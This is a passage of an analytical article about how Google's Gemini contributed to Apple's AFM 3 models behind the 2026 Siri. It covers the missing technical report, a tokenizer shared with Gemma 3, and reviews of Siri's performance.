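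The results also don't isolate Google's contribution. Apple did far more initial training than before, revised the design of the server model, and made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Apple could measure what Gemini added by training one model with Gemini's outputs and an otherwise identical one without them. A third, trained on Claude's outputs instead, would allow a fair comparison of the two suppliers as sources of training material. Apple may have tried something like this in 2025, but it hasn't published such an experiment.

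Subramanya said Cloud Pro's quality was comparable to that of Google's best models, but he gave no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would only show how close Apple had come to matching its supplier.

### The technical report

Apple promised to publish updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". It released the equivalent 2025 report on 17 July, according to a note in Apple (2025), less than six weeks after it introduced that year's models. No technical report on AFM 3 had appeared by early December 2026.

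Apple has also not published a model card (a standard description of what a model is and how it performs) for its larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. Simon (2026) therefore compiled one in October, in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, from measurements on a MacBook Pro. The model came last of four on 20 mathematics problems, although it used about a third as much energy as the best open model. Twenty problems are too few for a firm ranking, and Apple's guide warns developers not to use the model for basic maths.

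Simon's more interesting finding is that Apple's tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 pieces as Gemma 3, a set of models that Google lets anyone download. Simon calls this the one part of Google that an outsider can measure.

At least two explanations are plausible. Apple may have started from one of Google's models and kept its vocabulary. Or, if Gemini and Gemma share a vocabulary, Apple may have adopted it to make distillation easier, because a larger model's word probabilities are simplest to learn from when both models choose among the same pieces of text. Either explanation would fit the January statement that Apple's models would be "based on" Google's.

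Even if the missing report appeared, it might not show whether another supplier would have been better for Apple. In 2025 Apple compared its models with freely available ones of similar size. If it now compared AFM 3 with Claude and OpenAI's models, the results would show how far Apple still trailed them, but not how good its models would have been with a different partner.

### How people received the new Siri

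Early reviews of the test versions were mostly favourable. In June, Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, found Siri imperfect but "off to a solid start" beside Google's own assistant. A month later, Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, thought it would probably be a huge success, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it practical but plain. After a month of use, the new Siri had met all of Christoffel's main hopes (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, 2026). Cook told investors that early users' reviews had been "phenomenal", which was more favourable than these reviews were overall.

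Reviewers have been more critical since the release in September. In his review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) called Siri "a breath of fresh air" but its underlying models "subpar compared to the competition". He could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. He valued that Siri is built into the device, knows the user's personal context and can act inside apps, which he thought no other company could match.

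By November, reviews were mixed, according to Herrera, and Siri was well behind the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also trailed newer assistants, such as Meta's, that can shop or check bank statements on their own. Ternus acknowledged that Siri was "primarily request-based today" but said its architecture allowed for much more.

A Siri based on Claude would probably have had the same limits, because Apple decided that Siri would mostly wait for requests and built AFM 3 Cloud for speed and low running costs. The chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic run on their makers' own models but also come with tools that those companies designed, so comparing them with Siri doesn't show that Apple should have bought a model from either company. Google likewise deserves little of the credit for the features Viticci liked best, which depend mainly on Apple's software and its control of the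 device.

Viticci's criticism of the models is more relevant, because Google helped to make them. He linked to a benchmark result on Reddit and judged Apple's models to be vastly behind the best. That is hard to reconcile with Subramanya's description of Cloud Pro, unless the result was for the ordinary cloud model or the leading models had improved a lot since June. In either case, Apple might have lost just as much quality in adapting Claude, but reviewers can't test this because there is no Claude-based Siri.

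Outsiders can compare the models somewhat more directly using Apple's *Foundation Models framework*, its toolkit for adding language models to apps. In 2025 the toolkit gave developers access to Apple's on-device model, and it now works with any large language model, including Claude and Gemini. A developer could use it to test several models on the same app requests. This would separate the model from the rest of Siri, but it could not recreate Apple's original comparison because it would cover the models of late 2026. The January statement left out details about exclusivity, but the toolkit's support for other models indicates that Apple kept the right to let developers build competing models into their apps, whatever it promised Google.
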